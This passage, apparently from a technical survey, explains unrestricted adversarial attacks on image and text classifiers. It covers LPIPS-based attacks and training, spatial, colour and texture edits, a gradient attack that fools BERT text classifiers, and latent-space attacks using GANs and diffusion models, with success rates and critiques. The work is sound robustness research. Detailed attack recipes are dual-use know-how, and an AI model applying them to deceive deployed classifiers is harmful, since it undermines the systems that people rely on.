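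For a photograph, J is too large to invert, so the attack, called Perceptual PGD, approximates the step with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying vectors by JᵀJ. It then approximates the projection with Newton's method, usually in two or three iterations.

A second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), avoids most of this work with a penalty:

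maximise L(f(x'), y) − λ max(0, d(x, x') − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the LPIPS ball and grows linearly outside it. LPA starts with a penalty weight of λ = 0.01, multiplies it by ten whenever a round of gradient steps ends outside the ball, and stops after five rounds. If the image is still outside, LPA projects it back into the ball. LPA was the stronger of the two attacks in almost every test.

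### What people noticed

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tested whether LPIPS matches what people see by showing crowdsourcing workers a photograph and either an altered or an identical copy. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and the workers then said whether the two were the same or different. The study used seven attacks at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers. Workers answered "different" for 4.1% of the identical pairs.

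The average LPIPS distance of an attack's images, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even distances computed with an untrained network correlated better than L2 distance. An optimiser had produced some of the images under an LPIPS limit, which makes this a harder test than blur or random noise. But the correlation compares averages over groups of images, so LPIPS could still be wrong on individual images. The workers judged whether changes were visible, so their answers don't show whether a visibly different image still looks natural.

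### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training uses the min–max problem of Mądry and colleagues with an LPIPS ball in place of the norm ball. Running the full LPA on every training image would take too long, so the defender uses a faster version with one round of steps, during which λ rises from 1 to 10. This version skips the projection, so some of the adversarial images it produces lie outside the ball.

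The table gives accuracies from 2020, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. "Bending" moves pixels and "recolouring" remaps colours. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four attacks on it.

| Trained against | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Bending | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
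| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| Bending | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst of the four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| LPIPS, classifier's own features | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet features | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

The two LPIPS-trained networks were not trained on any of the four attacks, yet they withstood all four together slightly more often than the network trained on the worst of them. They also took about a quarter of the time to train. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with JPEG-based changes as a fifth attack, the best LPIPS-trained network had 32.5% accuracy against all five, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against L2 attacks.

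The training trades some accuracy for this breadth. The AlexNet version misclassifies more than a quarter of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and both versions do much worse against L∞ attacks than a network trained for them. The training also doesn't solve its own inner maximisation problem, since LPA reduced the most robust network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10, about the level of random guessing, and to 2.4% on the ImageNet subset. The attacks in the comparison were meant to be hard to see, so robustness to them is little evidence of robustness to visible changes, such as an obviously recoloured cat.

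### Searching over one kind of edit

The second substitute fixes a transformation T with adjustable settings φ and solves

maximise L(f(T(x; φ)), y) over the allowed φ.

If T is differentiable, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to φ, and the attacker can use the methods already described. Whether the label condition o(x') = y holds now depends on the choice of T. If every allowed edit preserves the label, the edit with the highest loss does too.

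#### Bending the image

In a flow-field attack, φ contains a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel, or 100,352 numbers for a 224 × 224 image. Each pixel of the new image takes its colour from a displaced position in the reference:

x'(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv).

If that position falls between pixels, the attack interpolates between the four nearest. At a sharp edge between black and white, moving by 0.3 of a pixel changes the brightness by 0.3, more than nine times an L∞ budget of 8/255. In a uniform area, the same movement does not change the brightness.

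Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, minimise a margin loss for a chosen wrong label plus τ times the penalty

Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²),

where the sum runs over neighbouring pixels p and q, and τ = 0.05. The penalty is large where neighbours move in different directions, which would make an edge look crinkled. It depends only on differences, so shifting the whole image costs nothing however far it moves, and a gradual bend costs little. Nothing in the formula stops a long bend from turning one digit into another.

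In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the attack produced the chosen label at least 99.95% of the time on three MNIST networks and at least 98.8% on two CIFAR-10 networks. The displacements were concentrated on edges and the main object. For larger photographs, they showed 93 workers an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered version 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

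Against networks trained with PGD, the flow-field attack still succeeded on 28% to 50% of images, while two norm-bounded attacks succeeded on 1% to 23%. The comparison favours the flow-field attack because it penalised distortion without setting a fixed limit on it.

#### Rotating and shifting

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) lets an attacker rotate an image by up to 30° either way and shift it horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of its size, with no penalty within these limits. Because each edit has only three parameters, the attacker can try a grid of 31 angles and 5 × 5 shifts, 775 combinations in all, using queries alone. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of ordinarily trained classifiers.

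| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random edit | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random edits | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Full grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps achieved about as much as one random rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low local maxima, and on MNIST large flat areas, where a gradient search gets stuck. For norm-bounded attacks, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that the local maxima had similar values. A score based only on gradients would therefore have greatly overstated robustness here.

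The outputs can look wrong because rotation leaves black corners and pushes parts of the picture out of the frame. To check whether lost content explained the errors, the team placed the images on a larger black canvas, so nothing was cut off, and retrained the classifiers. The grid still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Protection against pixel changes did not extend to these edits. On MNIST, the accuracy of a network trained against L∞ attacks fell to 1.2%, compared with 26% for an ordinary network. The best defence was to train on the worst of ten random edits of each image and, at test time, take a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies. This raised the grid accuracy to 98%, 82% and 56% on the three datasets.

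#### Changing colours

A recolouring attack can change pixels a great deal while keeping outlines and shading intact. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, in which φ describes a single function from old colours to new ones. The attacker chooses a new colour for each point on a three-dimensional grid of colours and interpolates between these points. Every pixel of a given colour gets the same replacement, so the attack cannot add noise to a wall of uniform colour.

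Each colour component may move only a limited distance. A penalty also adds up the differences between the shifts of neighbouring grid points, much as the flow-field penalty does for neighbouring pixels, so if green becomes lighter, yellow-green should too. An attack computed in red, green and blue coordinates produced bright green blotches in one photograph, but the result looked more realistic in CIELUV, a colour system in which equal distances correspond roughly to equal visible differences.

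ReColorAdv lowered the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%. Combined with other attacks, it lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 3.6%. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining two attacks can produce images that neither can produce alone. For example, an attacker who may brighten an image by 10% can raise a pixel of brightness 0.80 to 0.88, and one with an L∞ budget of 0.03 can raise it to 0.83. An attacker allowed both changes can raise it to 0.91.

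A single colour function changes a given colour the same way everywhere, so if it turns a blue car green, it also turns a sky of that blue green. Region-based attacks address this. ColorFool (2019) changes the colours of separate regions according to what is known about colour perception, and it doesn't need the victim's gradients. Natural Color Fool (2022) draws on realistic colour distributions. cAdv (Bhattad et al., 2019) recolours images with a neural network that normally adds colour to greyscale photographs, and searches over the colour hints that guide it. Because these hints are chosen to fool the classifier, an object can still get an odd colour even when the palette is plausible.

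*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compares two of these older attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. ColorFool fooled a Swin transformer on 60.6% of the images, and Natural Color Fool on 83.6%. The same edited images fooled ten other classifiers less often, with average success rates of 28% for ColorFool and 32% for Natural Color Fool. Automatic quality scores do not consistently favour either attack. Natural Color Fool's images are closer to the originals by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, but ColorFool's images score higher on all five measures that rate an image without its original.

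#### Transferring texture

tAdv, from the same work as cAdv, borrows the texture of another picture. A pretrained network describes texture by how strongly its feature channels vary together, regardless of where in the image they respond. The attacker changes the photograph to bring these correlations closer to those of the texture source, while also lowering the loss on a wrong label. The first term acts as the penalty, since it favours texture that occurs in a real picture over arbitrary noise.

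Because this description ignores position, it can favour fur-like patterns on a smooth wall as much as on an animal, and such patterns make an output look wrong even when the outlines are intact. Altering texture is also more likely than rotating the image to change the correct label, because some classes differ mainly in texture.

### Text: discrete changes and two penalties

Text has no equivalent of a barely visible perturbation, because words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. Even one edit can change the true label; for example, inserting "not" may reverse the meaning of a sentence.

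Some attacks on text limit the number of characters they change. Others replace words only with synonyms, words with similar embeddings, or words that a language model suggests for the gap. These attacks usually try substitutions one at a time and keep those that help.

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) make the search continuous. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) and a vocabulary of V tokens, φ is a table Θ with n rows and V columns. A softmax turns each row into probabilities for the token at that position. Initially, the original token in each row has a score of 12 or 15 and all others have 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000, these scores give the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively.

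The classifier normally looks up one vector for each token. During the attack, it instead receives an average of all the vectors, weighted by slightly randomised probabilities. A position might hold 70% "camel" and 30% "animal". This average changes smoothly with Θ, so the attacker can compute a gradient and minimise

E[ℓ(π, y)] + λ₁ · NLL(π) + λ₂ · (1 − R(x, π)),

where π stands for the randomised probabilities and the average E also covers the two penalties.

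- ℓ is a margin loss, which falls to zero once the classifier prefers a wrong label by a set margin.
- NLL is the negative log-likelihood under a language model. It is low when each token is a likely continuation of those before it, so it penalises text that isn't fluent.
- R is BERTScore. It matches every token of the original with the most similar token of the new text, judging each token in its context, and averages the similarities with more weight on rare tokens.

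After 100 gradient steps, the attacker draws actual texts from the probabilities until one fools the classifier.

On AG News, a set of short news items in four categories, the attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 3.0%. In a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the attack produced the phrase "accessrage negotiations" when run without the fluency penalty. With the penalty, it changed the European Union to Barcelona, which is good English but describes an impossible event.

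The similarity penalty doesn't guarantee that an edit preserves the correct label. In one task, the classifier must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence stated that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these exist, and the second denied that any limit had been assigned. Guo and colleagues list as a success a change from "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", after which the classifier answered that the second sentence follows. That answer is at least defensible because the edit removed the contradiction, so changing one word may have changed the correct label, as in the dog photograph example.

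The method can only replace tokens, so it can't add or remove a word to repair the grammar. It also optimises far more parameters than necessary. For a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000, Θ has 1.5 million entries, although most successful attacks change only a few tokens.

### Image edits described in words

A September 2026 attack by Song, Go and Jung combines the two cases by editing an image through text. Its φ is an instruction p, such as a request for fog, and an image editor G produces x' = G(x, p). The attacker sees only the victim's scores, may send at most 100 queries per photograph, and uses a search method called Adversarial Scenario Attack.

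1. A model that reads both images and text proposes three instructions: one for the background, one for the weather or atmosphere, and one for materials or colours.
2. The editor carries out each instruction, and the victim scores the results.
3. The attack joins promising instructions with "and", and keeps an addition only if it raises the margin of the best wrong label over the true one.
4. If the victim mislabels an image, the proposing model compares it with the original. It rejects the image if the main object has changed or the edit looks implausible.
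5. The scores and any objections go into the next round of proposals.

Across eight ImageNet classifiers, the attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of photographs, and successful searches took 6 to 14 queries on average. On the Swin transformer, its success rate was 89.3%, compared with 23.9% for the best of four earlier query attacks. Most query attacks work within a norm bound, so part of the gap comes from this attack's looser constraint.

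Some instructions also worked on new photographs. Song, Go and Jung took the instructions found on the Swin transformer and applied them unchanged to 21,500 other images of the same classes. The average success rate over eleven classifiers was 43.4%, compared with 31.1% for instructions written without the guided search. As defined, this rate seems to include images that a classifier would mislabel without any edit, and the ordinary ResNet-50 in the rotation tests mislabelled 24% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. The 12-point difference between the two kinds of instruction is therefore more informative than the 43.4%.

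It is less certain whether the images are natural, because the same model writes the instructions and approves the results, and the other reported checks are automatic scores. A new background may also bring in an object from another ImageNet class, so the team counted a prediction as a failure if the instruction had named the predicted class, which happened in 0.9% to 6.5% of instructions. This rule would miss any such object that the editor added but that the instruction had not named.

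### Coverage against ease of checking

One objection to hand-picked edits is that each kind covers a tiny part of the natural set. Turning and shifting a photograph of a cat will never produce a photograph of the same cat from behind, or of a different cat. The CIFAR-10 results support this objection, since a classifier trained to resist one kind of change could still fail under another. The network trained against bending had 53.9% accuracy under bending but 0.1% under L∞ changes, and the one trained against recolouring had 0% under bending.

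The usual reply is that such edits are easy to interpret and check. If a classifier fails on an image rotated by 20°, its designer knows what went wrong and can add rotated images to the training set. Someone can also inspect the most extreme rotations and shifts once and approve the whole range, instead of judging each attack image. A grid search can cover that range closely, so finding no attack is good evidence that the classifier withstands those edits.

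This reply is convincing for rotation but much less so for the broader attacks. Nobody can inspect the extremes of a flow field with 100,352 numbers, and no grid can cover it. An instruction such as "add fog" is easy to read, but the editor may change things that the instruction doesn't mention. The wider the range of edits, the more the attacker depends on a smoothness penalty or an automatic judge to keep the image natural, and these are only proxies for naturalness, as LPIPS is. Narrow edits are therefore good for finding and explaining particular failures. If an edit fools the classifier, and people confirm that the image looks natural and its label is still correct, this proves that the classifier fails somewhere in the natural set, but a failed search rules out only the edits it covered.

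## Searching the latent space of a generative model

A generator trained on real photographs should produce images that resemble them, so an attacker who searches only among its outputs does not need a formula for naturalness. If g is the generator and z its latent code, the attacker sets x' = g(z) and solves

maximise L(f(g(z)), y) over z.

Most attacks also keep z close to a starting code z*, which is either random or comes from inverting a photograph:

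maximise L(f(g(z)), y) over z, subject to ‖z − z*‖ ≤ κ.

Bounding the norm in latent space instead of pixel space turns the unrestricted problem back into a norm-bounded one, and PGD works almost unchanged. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent code z is Jᵀ times the gradient with respect to the pixels, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixel values with respect to the entries of z.

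Suppose the earlier three-pixel image, with input gradient (1, 3, −2), has a code with two entries. Raising the first entry by 1 brightens pixels 1 and 2 by 0.1 each, and raising the second by 1 brightens pixels 2 and 3 by 0.1 each. The latent gradient is then (0.4, 0.1). If each entry can change by at most 1, the attacker raises both, which changes the pixels by (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and raises the loss by about 0.5. An attacker who could change every pixel separately by up to 0.2 would raise it by about 1.2. The latent attacker brightens the third pixel even though this lowers the loss, because the entry that controls it also brightens the second. If pixels in real images vary together in the same way, this restriction helps keep the result natural.

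### Reliability and coverage

Replacing the natural images of class y with the outputs of g is harmless assuming reliability (every output looks natural and shows class y) and coverage (g can produce every natural image of class y).

If g is reliable, every misclassified output is a genuine adversarial example. If g has full coverage and an exhaustive search finds no misclassified output, the classifier is right about every natural image of the class. When g has both properties, the latent problem has the same maximum as the completed problem.

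Even a low generator error rate can make many of the attack's apparent successes false, because the attack keeps only images on which the classifier disagrees with the requested label. Suppose a generator given the label 4 produces another digit for 1% of latent codes. The classifier reads those other digits correctly but misreads 1% of the genuine 4s. An attacker who tries random codes and keeps the apparent errors will keep a genuine 4 from 0.99% of codes and another digit from 1%, so only about half of the kept images show a 4. If the classifier misreads only 0.1% of the genuine 4s, that share falls to 9%.

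Most GANs cannot produce every natural image because their latent codes are short. The outputs of a GAN with a 128-entry code form a set with at most 128 dimensions, whereas MNIST images have 784 pixel values. Most photographs lie at least slightly outside such a set, so inversion is seldom exact. A failed search also gives no evidence about whether adversarial examples exist among the images the generator cannot produce.

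A generator that covers more images can be less reliable as a naturalness constraint. A diffusion model's latent code has the same dimension as the image it works on, and sampling is reversible if it adds no further noise and takes small enough steps. Every image, including static, can then be generated from some starting noise. The condition x' = g(z) therefore excludes no images, and only the choice of z can keep the image natural.

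### Generating an image from scratch

Song and colleagues trained their label-conditioned generator g(z, y) together with an auxiliary classifier c, which predicts the class of an image. To make the victim output a wrong label t, they minimise

−log p(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ*| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y)),

where z* is a random code and m is the number of entries in it.

The first term is the victim's cross-entropy loss on the label t. The λ₁ term is zero while every entry of the code stays within ε of its starting value, and grows linearly beyond that. Without it, the search might find the same image for a class every time. The λ₂ term is low when the auxiliary classifier still recognises class y, so it is a proxy for the label condition. It helps only if the auxiliary classifier and the victim make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesise that they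 do. In all their MNIST experiments they set λ₂ to zero, so only the generator and the λ₁ term kept the digit in its class.

An optional version adds pixel noise, with x' = g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ). The search adjusts τ, which has one entry per pixel value, and the tanh keeps the noise between −ε_attack and ε_attack. Song and colleagues argue that small noise does not change the true label. That is plausible for the limit of 0.03 they set on house numbers and faces. On MNIST, however, they allowed 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues later found that changes of that size can alter the label people give MNIST images.

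If the search fails to fool the victim, it starts again from another random code. Five crowdsourcing workers then label each successful image, which counts as confirmed if the majority chooses the requested class. The table shows the percentage of images confirmed for untargeted attacks without noise on two MNIST classifiers with certificates. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit per classifier.

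| Classifier | Confirmed, all digits | Confirmed, digit 1 | Certified limit on errors, L∞ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 86.6 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Kolter and Wong | 88.8 | 57.3 | 5.8 |

The two percentages in the second row have different denominators, so they don't show the error rate rising from at most 5.8% to 88.8%. The certificate limits the share of all images in a dataset that a small perturbation could turn into errors. Song and colleagues' figure is a share of generated images that the classifier had already failed to label as requested, so it measures how often the generator drew the right digit when the classifier disagreed with it, not how often the classifier fails. If one classifier misread the generator's output for one code in ten and another for one in ten million, the search would, with enough restarts, return 1,000 images against each, and people might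 confirm 88.8% in both cases.

The experiment shows that both classifiers misclassify thousands of digits that most people can read. But across the datasets, only about half of the images got the same label from all five workers, so many of the confirmed images would not count if all five had to agree.

Workers judged that about half of the images intended as 1s were not 1s. The digit with the next-lowest agreement was 7, at 80.8% and 81.4% for the two classifiers. Since 1 was the worst digit for both classifiers, the cause is probably the generator or the shape of the digit. If the classifiers seldom misclassify a genuine 1, the search would mostly find codes for which the generator produces something else, as in the example of the 4s.

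Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. The generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, while the classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. Using a bound for random matrices, they argue that a small change to the code should usually change the generator's output less than a small change to the image changes the classifier's output. When the two networks disagree, the classifier would then be more likely to be wrong. The argument treats the derivatives of both networks as independent random numbers, which is a strong assumption for trained networks. On the digit 1, the generator was wrong about as often as the classifier.

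Song and colleagues also tested how natural the generated digits looked. For comparison, they raised the budget of a PGD attack until it succeeded about as often as their own, at 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other. Workers then saw an adversarial digit next to a real one and had to pick out the artificial one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The generated digits looked more natural than the PGD images, since workers picked them out 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 92.9% and 87.6%, but both rates were still well above chance.

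The attack also worked on networks trained with PGD, with confirmed shares of 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on house numbers and 91.1% on faces labelled by sex. The confirmed MNIST digits transferred poorly. An ordinary ResNet still labelled 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.3% of normal test digits. The added pixel noise lowered the ResNet's accuracy to 73.8% and that of Kolter and Wong's classifier from 84.3% to 63.0%. For these two classifiers, much of the transfer came from the pixel noise rather than the latent search.

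### Searching near an existing image

A search that begins at the code of an existing image can take its label from the dataset. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, map the input to a latent space with a GAN and, as Song and colleagues describe it, look for adversarial examples "in the vicinity of the latent code". This is the minimum-distance form of the problem with codes in place of pixels:

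minimise ‖z − z*‖ over z, subject to f(g(z)) ≠ y.

The search draws random codes at increasing distances from z* until one fools the classifier, so it needs no gradients. It also counts a nearby code as a success if that code generates a different object.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) uses the norm-bounded form and calls the results on-manifold adversarial examples, where the manifold is the curved, low-dimensional set on which real images are supposed to lie. The paper addresses the label problem in two ways. Its synthetic dataset of letters records the settings behind every image, such as font, position and slant, so these can be changed without changing the letter. For real datasets, it trains a separate generative model for each class. The paper concludes that on-manifold examples are essentially ordinary test errors and that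 training on them improves accuracy on clean images, while ordinary norm-bounded attacks leave the manifold. On this view, robustness to latent attacks and accuracy are much the same. The conclusion depends on reliability, which holds by construction for the synthetic letters but only approximately for a trained generator.

Latent-HSJA, from *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022), searches the latent space of a face-generating GAN to attack a classifier that returns only labels. The search uses a decision-based attack that was designed for pixels.

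*AdvDiffuser* (2023) instead adds classifier gradients during denoising. It criticises latent searches in general, arguing that changing a code noticeably alters what the image shows and that the results are often vague and of poor quality.

### ACA: changing the starting noise

Large diffusion models made it possible to invert and alter ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues' Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from captions and works on compressed versions of the images. Let x₀ be the compressed photograph and x_T the starting noise, which serves as the code.

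To find x_T, the attack runs the denoising process backwards. At each step, the network estimates the noise n in the current mixture xₜ, given an automatically generated caption. The attack removes this noise and mixes it back in at the next level:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · n) / √aₜ,

xₜ₊₁ = √aₜ₊₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₊₁) · n.

This would be exact if the steps were infinitely small. With 50 steps, each one introduces a slight error, and Stable Diffusion's usual way of following a caption enlarges the errors. It replaces n with 7.5 times the estimate for the caption minus 6.5 times the estimate for an empty caption. Chen and colleagues therefore record the path from x₀ to x_T without this amplification. They then switch it on and, at every denoising step, adjust the numbers that represent the empty caption until the process returns to the recorded path. Inversion alone raises the classifiers' average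 error rate by only about half a percentage point.

The attack then adds a change δ to x_T and takes ten steps of the form

mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

δₖ = Π(δₖ₋₁ + 0.04 · sign(mₖ)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the objective with respect to x_T, mₖ is a running total of the rescaled gradients, and Π projects δ back to within κ = 0.1. If this limit applies to each entry separately, an entry that keeps moving in one direction reaches it on the third step. Typical starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 per entry, so each entry moves by at most a tenth of that.

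The exact gradient would have to pass through all 50 denoising steps, which needs more memory than a graphics card has. Chen and colleagues approximate it with a "skip gradient". Solving the mixing formula for x₀ gives x₀ = (x_T − √(1 − a_T) · n) / √a_T. If n is treated as fixed, the derivative of x₀ with respect to x_T is the constant 1/√a_T, about 14.6. This ignores the dependence of n on x_T, through which the network shapes the picture. The constant does not affect the update, because dividing by ‖∇L‖₁ cancels it. In effect, ACA computes how the loss responds to each entry of the finished compressed image and moves the same entry of the starting noise in the direction that increases the loss.

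Despite this crude gradient, ACA's images fool unseen classifiers more often than those of earlier attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they fooled nine other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.9% for Natural Color Fool, the best of the earlier attacks. The gap was widest on some transformers, such as Swin, where the rates were 51.9% and 19.8%. Against eleven defences, ACA averaged 58.1% and Natural Color Fool 31.2%. On the surrogates, ACA succeeded 88% to 93% of the time, while several older attacks reached 96% or more.

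Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to the manifold of natural images, which doesn't depend on any classifier's architecture, and to the self-attention layers that diffusion models share with transformers. But an attack could also appear to transfer well because it removes or replaces the object in the photograph. Nearly every classifier would then stop giving the original label, and the success rate would count each of them as fooled.

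### SCA: keeping more of the photograph

Pan and colleagues designed the Semantic-Consistent Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (SCA) to prevent such losses. They attribute the losses to approximate inversion, which lets even a small change to the code greatly alter the picture.

SCA inverts the photograph exactly. For each noise level t, it mixes the compressed photograph with fresh, independent noise:

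xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε̃ₜ.

It then works down from x_T. At each step, the denoising network predicts a mean μ̂ₜ for the next, cleaner mixture, and SCA stores the difference between the actual mixture and the prediction:

zₜ = (xₜ₋₁ − μ̂ₜ) / σₜ,

where σₜ is the amount of random noise that the sampler normally adds. If a value in xₜ₋₁ is 0.62, the prediction is 0.50 and σₜ is 0.1, then zₜ is 1.2 for that value. During generation, xₜ₋₁ = μ̂ₜ + σₜzₜ returns exactly 0.62. The stored differences thus contain whatever the network would have got wrong.

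The attack solves

maximise L(f(x'), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ,

where x' is the image generated from x_T + δ with all the zₜ held fixed. The limit κ is again 0.1, and a more detailed caption guides the process. Pan and colleagues drop ACA's penalty on pixel differences, which they found did little to preserve meaning.

SCA also replaces the skip gradient. It makes small random changes to x_T, runs the generator on each, and estimates the gradient from how the output changes. When both methods were tested within SCA, success rates on four unseen classifiers averaged 23.5% with the skip gradient and 56.7% with the random changes. SCA uses only 10 to 20 denoising steps, and the skip gradient's approximation error is larger with fewer steps, so this test doesn't show that the skip gradient is equally poor within ACA. The shorter process also makes SCA faster, at about 10 seconds per image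 instead of 125.

The next table gives success rates, in per cent, averaged over the nine classifiers other than the surrogate. Pan and colleagues' published averages for SCA are about three to four points higher than the table's because they include the surrogate, while their averages for ACA exclude it. The two attacks transfer equally well when the surrogate is excluded for both.

| Surrogate | Natural Color Fool | ACA | SCA |
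|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT | 40.9 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 40.3 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 41.9 | 59.5 | 59.3 |
| ViT-B | 35.4 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

Pan and colleagues also compared each attack's images with the originals. ACA had the lowest CLIP similarity of the ten attacks (0.744, compared with 0.890 for SCA), the lowest SSIM (0.51, compared with 0.82) and the highest LPIPS distance (0.60, compared with 0.14). SSIM and LPIPS respond to any visible change, so they can't show that the meaning has changed. CLIP similarity should reflect meaning more closely, but it was only 0.786 for an attack that merely bends the image slightly, compared with 0.885 for the heavy recolouring of Natural Color Fool. These measurements therefore show that ACA changes photographs far more than SCA does, but the evidence that it changes their meaning comes mainly from examples such as the woman who disappears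 from the sled.

Lost content is probably a minor factor in ACA's transfer, unless SCA's images also lose their labels in ways that these measures miss. If lost content were the main source, SCA should transfer clearly worse than ACA, because it seems to keep much more of the photograph, but it transfers just as well.

Exact inversion weakens the original argument, though, because SCA's procedure works for any compressed image, natural or not. Given the compressed version of a patch of static, it would find stored differences that reproduce that version exactly. With the stored differences as part of its latent code, the generator can produce practically anything the compression can represent, so coming from a diffusion model is no evidence that an image looks natural. SCA's images stay close to the photograph because most of the information about the photograph is in the zₜ, which the attack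 never changes.

### Restoring limits on the pixels

Two recent attacks put explicit limits back on the changes to the image. IDATA confines the changes to low frequencies, meaning variations that spread smoothly over large areas. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, restore a soft version of the L∞ limit. They leave out the denoising process and use only the two networks with which Stable Diffusion compresses and decompresses images. The code z starts as the compressed photograph, g is the decoder, and the attack solves

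minimise −E[L(f(T(g(z))), y)] + λ · (1/d) Σ max(|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0) over z.

E averages over random resizings and crops T so that the attack still works after other classifiers preprocess the image. The second term is zero if every pixel value stays within ε = 16/255 of the original. Shaar and colleagues chose a penalty over a projection because clipping the pixels would give an image that the decoder might not be able to produce, and no simple limit on the code corresponds to a limit on the pixels. The attack also blurs the change to the code slightly after every tenth step.

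With λ = 10, the penalty is small compared with the possible gain in classifier loss. If every pixel value exceeds the limit by 0.05, the penalty is 0.5, and lowering the true label's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the loss by 2.3. The table shows the effect of each part, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The middle column converts the reported average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of pixel error, into a root-mean-square change per pixel value.

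| Version | Success (%) | Typical pixel change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression only | 10.2 | 12.8/255 | 34.6 |
| Latent search | 96.8 | 25.9/255 | 122.1 |
| Latent search, pixel penalty | 96.5 | 24.8/255 | 119.9 |
| Latent search, blurring | 82.0 | 18.1/255 | 85.0 |
| Full attack, with random resizing | 89.9 | 19.7/255 | 96.9 |

Even the full attack's images typically break the limit, because their root-mean-square change exceeds 16/255, the most the limit allows. The pixel penalty makes little difference. Blurring improves quality far more, but used alone it lowers the success rate by nearly 15 points.

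The full attack transferred to the eight classifiers other than the surrogate 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 82.2% for the best competing attack, which works directly on pixels. It also got past DiffPure, a defence that tries to remove adversarial changes with a diffusion model, on 63.9% of images, compared with at most 35.5% for the other attacks. Shaar and colleagues attribute both results to the decoder, which turns changes to the code into smooth, low-frequency changes that affect different classifiers and are hard to separate from the photograph by purification.

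This attack's images didn't look natural to people. Eight participants judged single images as original or modified. They called 91.5% of clean photographs original, but only 19.0% of the attack's images, about the same as one of the pixel attacks (19.2%). DiffAttack, which uses a full diffusion model, reached 57.0%, but its success rate averaged only 45.9% over the eight unseen classifiers. With eight participants these figures are rough, but the gap between 19% and 91.5% is too large to be due to chance.

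Latent Transfer Attack also supports the earlier suspicion that attacks on a proxy look natural partly because they stop early. When Shaar and colleagues increased the number of steps from 50 to 200, the success rate rose steadily, but LPIPS and FID got worse. The decoder could already produce lower-quality images, and the longer search found more of them.

How much this counts against generators depends on the type. The decoder was trained to reconstruct photographs from their own codes, and nothing in its design ensures that other codes yield natural images. Its guarantee of naturalness is therefore weak, and the attack needs further limits to keep the picture presentable. A full diffusion model provides a stronger guarantee. In Pan and colleagues' tests, ACA's images scored higher than the unaltered photographs on all five automatic measures of image quality. This also suggests that polish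 raises scores on these measures, since an altered image can hardly be more natural than a real photograph. ACA's limit on the code mainly preserves the content, because the generator could just as easily produce an attractive picture of something else.

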